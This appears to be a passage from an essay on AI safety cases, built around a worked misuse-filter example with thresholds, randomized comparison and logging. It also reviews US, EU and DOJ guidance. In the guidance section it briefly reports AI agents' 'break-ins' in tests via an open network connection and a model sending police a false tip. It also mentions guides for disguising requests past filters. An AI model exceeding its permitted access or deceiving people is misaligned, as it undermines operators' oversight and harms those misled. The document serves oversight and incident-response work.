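A developer is unlikely to monitor a weakness that nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2021, therefore requires a search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Whoever writes the case must refute each defeater, change the system or the claim to deal with it, or openly accept the remaining risk.

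In the RobotCorp exercise, Barrett and colleagues recorded three ways timing could undermine the claim that staff could take the coding agent down. Too long might pass between detection and response, AI capabilities might grow while the claim was in force, and the agent's code might already be in robots that customers had bought. They also suggest treating a decision-maker's vague unease as a reason to look for a defeater, and asking decision-makers to list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

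For the filter, one obvious defeater is a published guide to disguising requests. If the developer wrote that its trial had included disguised requests, a reviewer can check whether the trial justified that answer. If the developer recorded the defeater and did nothing about it, it can't later claim that nobody thought of the problem. The dissenting report that OpenAI now requires for its training runs could serve the same purpose.

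New defeaters will also appear after launch. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that a company often builds its product on another company's model, which the supplier can change without notice. The evidence in the safety case may then describe a model that the company no longer uses.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a "dynamic safety case management system" for AI, which combines UL 4600's indicators with arguments that software can partly recheck whenever the AI system or its surroundings change. Lee and colleagues build on this idea with reusable templates that link claims to live measurements. They also propose a registry to preserve each approved version of a safety case.

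The registry may be the most useful part for a later reviewer, who needs the March version of the safety case to judge a decision made in March. If staff raise a threshold after every breach and keep only the latest version, the safety case will always appear valid. This is much harder to do if an outside organisation holds dated copies.

### A one-page record for the filter

Suppose the developer has 2,000 accounts, and past months suggest that each random half would have about five incidents a week without the filter. Its record could look like this:

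| Part of the record | Entry | Threshold, owner or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | While the assumptions below hold, the filter prevents at least half of misuse incidents | The planned comparison |
| Supporting claim | The filter blocks 95% of plainly worded malware requests in English | Ten or more of 100 new test requests get through in a week |
| Assumption | Every request passes through the filter | The model answers requests without a filter decision for more than a minute |
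| Assumption | Attacks stay near their usual level | More than ten incidents in a week among accounts without the filter |
| Assumption | Requests resemble those in the trial | Staff can't match more than 10% of a weekly sample to a kind of request in the trial |
| Assumption | Misusers have no similar model without a filter | Any such release, after which the developer writes a new record |
| Exclusion | Theft of the model | Head of security, who maintains a separate safety case |
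| Exclusion | Stolen customer passwords | Each customer, under its contract |
| Open defeater | Somebody may publish a guide to disguising requests | Misuse team retests the filter within three days of finding one |
| Planned comparison | A random half of accounts gets the filter and the rest wait | Count the first 60 incidents, leaving out weeks when an assumption fails |
| Result against the filter | Too many incidents among accounts with the filter | 27 or more of the 60 |

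The 27 comes from assuming that the filter prevents exactly half of incidents. Accounts with the filter would then have one incident for every two in the other group, or about 20 of the first 60, and would reach 27 or more by chance only about 4% of the time. If the filter does nothing, the expected number is 30, and the filter will fail the test about 82% of the time. Collecting 60 incidents should take around eight weeks.

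This comparison is much better at exposing a useless filter than at proving that a good one meets the claim. To show with similar confidence that the filter prevents more than half of incidents, the developer would need 13 or fewer among the filtered accounts. A filter that prevents 60% would produce a result that low only about 15% of the time. If the developer works this out before launch, it can run a longer comparison or make a more modest claim, and it would have no good reason to present a result of, say, 22 as proof.

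The rule recorded before deployment clearly applies to the surge that followed the criminal forum's guide. During the surge, accounts without the filter had about 25 incidents a week, far above the threshold of ten, so the developer leaves those weeks out of the main comparison and reports them separately, as it said it would.

The record would also catch the power cut that made requests bypass the filter, even though nobody listed it. The alarm monitors the assumption that every request passes through the filter, so it goes off after a minute whatever the reason for a bypass.

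### An event that nobody listed

Now suppose that four weeks after launch, police shut down a website that sold ready-made malware prompts to beginners. Most of the beginners give up, which leaves mainly skilled misusers, whom the filter rarely stops. Accounts with the filter produce 12 of the first 30 incidents and 15 of the next 30. The total is 27 of 60, so the filter fails its test.

None of the indicators shows a problem. Attacks have become rarer, every request still passes through the filter, and staff can match the skilled requests to examples in the trial. The staff checked whether the kinds of request were familiar, but not whether the proportion of each kind had changed.

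The record still supports several conclusions. Because accounts got the filter at random, comparing those with and without it still fairly measures its effect over those weeks. The developer can't present the quiet weeks after the operation as a success, since its rule counts incidents rather than days. The main claim failed as written, because it included no condition about the share of beginners. The developer should add an indicator for that share to the next version of the claim, but can't use it to change the verdict on this one.

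The record can't settle whether the filter would have prevented half of incidents if the beginners had stayed, because twelve of the first 30 is consistent both with a filter that prevents half and with one that prevents nothing. Staff could use the logs to analyse beginners and skilled misusers separately, but they would be choosing that analysis after seeing the result, so it would be better as a plan for the next trial than as a defence of this filter. The record also shows that the developer didn't anticipate the police operation, but not whether it should have.

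### What governments ask for

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, voluntary guidance for developers that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies have had to use for AI since a presidential order in September. The guidance contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It recommends that, before anything goes wrong, developers set indicators and severity scores, run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and tell agents clearly what the limits of a task are.

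The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Such an action counts even if it affects no outsider or the agent exploited a misconfiguration caused by human error. A break-in would therefore still count if the agent used an open network connection like the one in Anthropic's tests. But if hidden instructions from an attacker directed the agent, the agencies don't treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A developer may be unable to tell whether an attacker directed the agent unless it has logged everything the agent read.

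Developers also need to choose a definition of control incidents before they start counting them. The NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", which seems to leave out some events that the joint guidance includes.

According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and reports after each incident. He describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. With all three dates on record, a reviewer can see that most of the delay was in detection rather than reporting.

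These practices mainly help developers contain and reconstruct incidents. A developer could follow all ten and still not know how much harm its filter prevents, so it would also need a planned comparison.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with outdated safety arguments. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reason to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and developments that make earlier tests less relevant. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

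The trigger for incidents with similar models is sensible, because Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the word "materially" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Thresholds written before launch would help a regulator tell when an update was due.

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors will ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI did (Robinson, 2026). One sample question is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. The guidance creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records.

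### Are the records worth the trouble?

Detailed logs are too expensive to keep forever. Under CISA's guidance, every logging decision should trace back to a question someone would need to answer after an incident, which should prevent much unnecessary storage. The developer could keep full logs of blocked requests and confirmed incidents, plus a random sample of the rest.

Keeping all records but deleting them after a short time is risky. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 60 days, it could not have replayed the January and April break-ins.

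Test logs needn't contain any customer's data, so privacy is a weaker objection to keeping them than to keeping logs of ordinary use. Some customers insist on zero data retention, which generally means that the company supplying the model doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A developer could still keep the time, the filter's version and its decision. Those records would show that the filter ran, but not whether a request should have been let through. Prosecutors will ask whether choosing zero retention was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. It isn't yet clear how they will treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy law.

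A developer might also choose indicators that it can easily meet. UL 4600 leaves plenty of room for this because it defines "safe" by reference to the safety case itself. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), this leaves the creator of the safety case to define "safe".

Reviewers can detect a lenient threshold by asking how often a bad system would breach it. If the filter's developer had set the threshold at 25 of the 100 test requests instead of ten, a filter that missed 15% of requests would breach it in fewer than one week in 100. An outsider should also write the test requests, since staff who know the filter well can easily write ones it will block. UL 4600 recommends comparing what leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, which should eventually reveal indicators that stay within their limits while incidents rise.

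The legal objection is harder to answer. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A list of defeaters could too. TEPCO's own calculation of a 15.7 metre tsunami became some of the strongest evidence that the company had been warned.

Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that prosecutors may credit a sensible programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", and that early detection and self-reporting can strongly support a finding that the programme worked. This offers companies some reassurance, but the guidance is for federal prosecutors and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from using the same records. GovAI's proposed protections for companies that report early and candidly would help if governments adopted them.

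Even without such protection, a careful developer is better off keeping records. If the filter fails during a power cut, the developer will want to prove that it tested the restart order and had good reason to think that order was safe. Records are most dangerous to a company that writes down a serious doubt and then ignores it, and that company should fix the problem or delay the launch.
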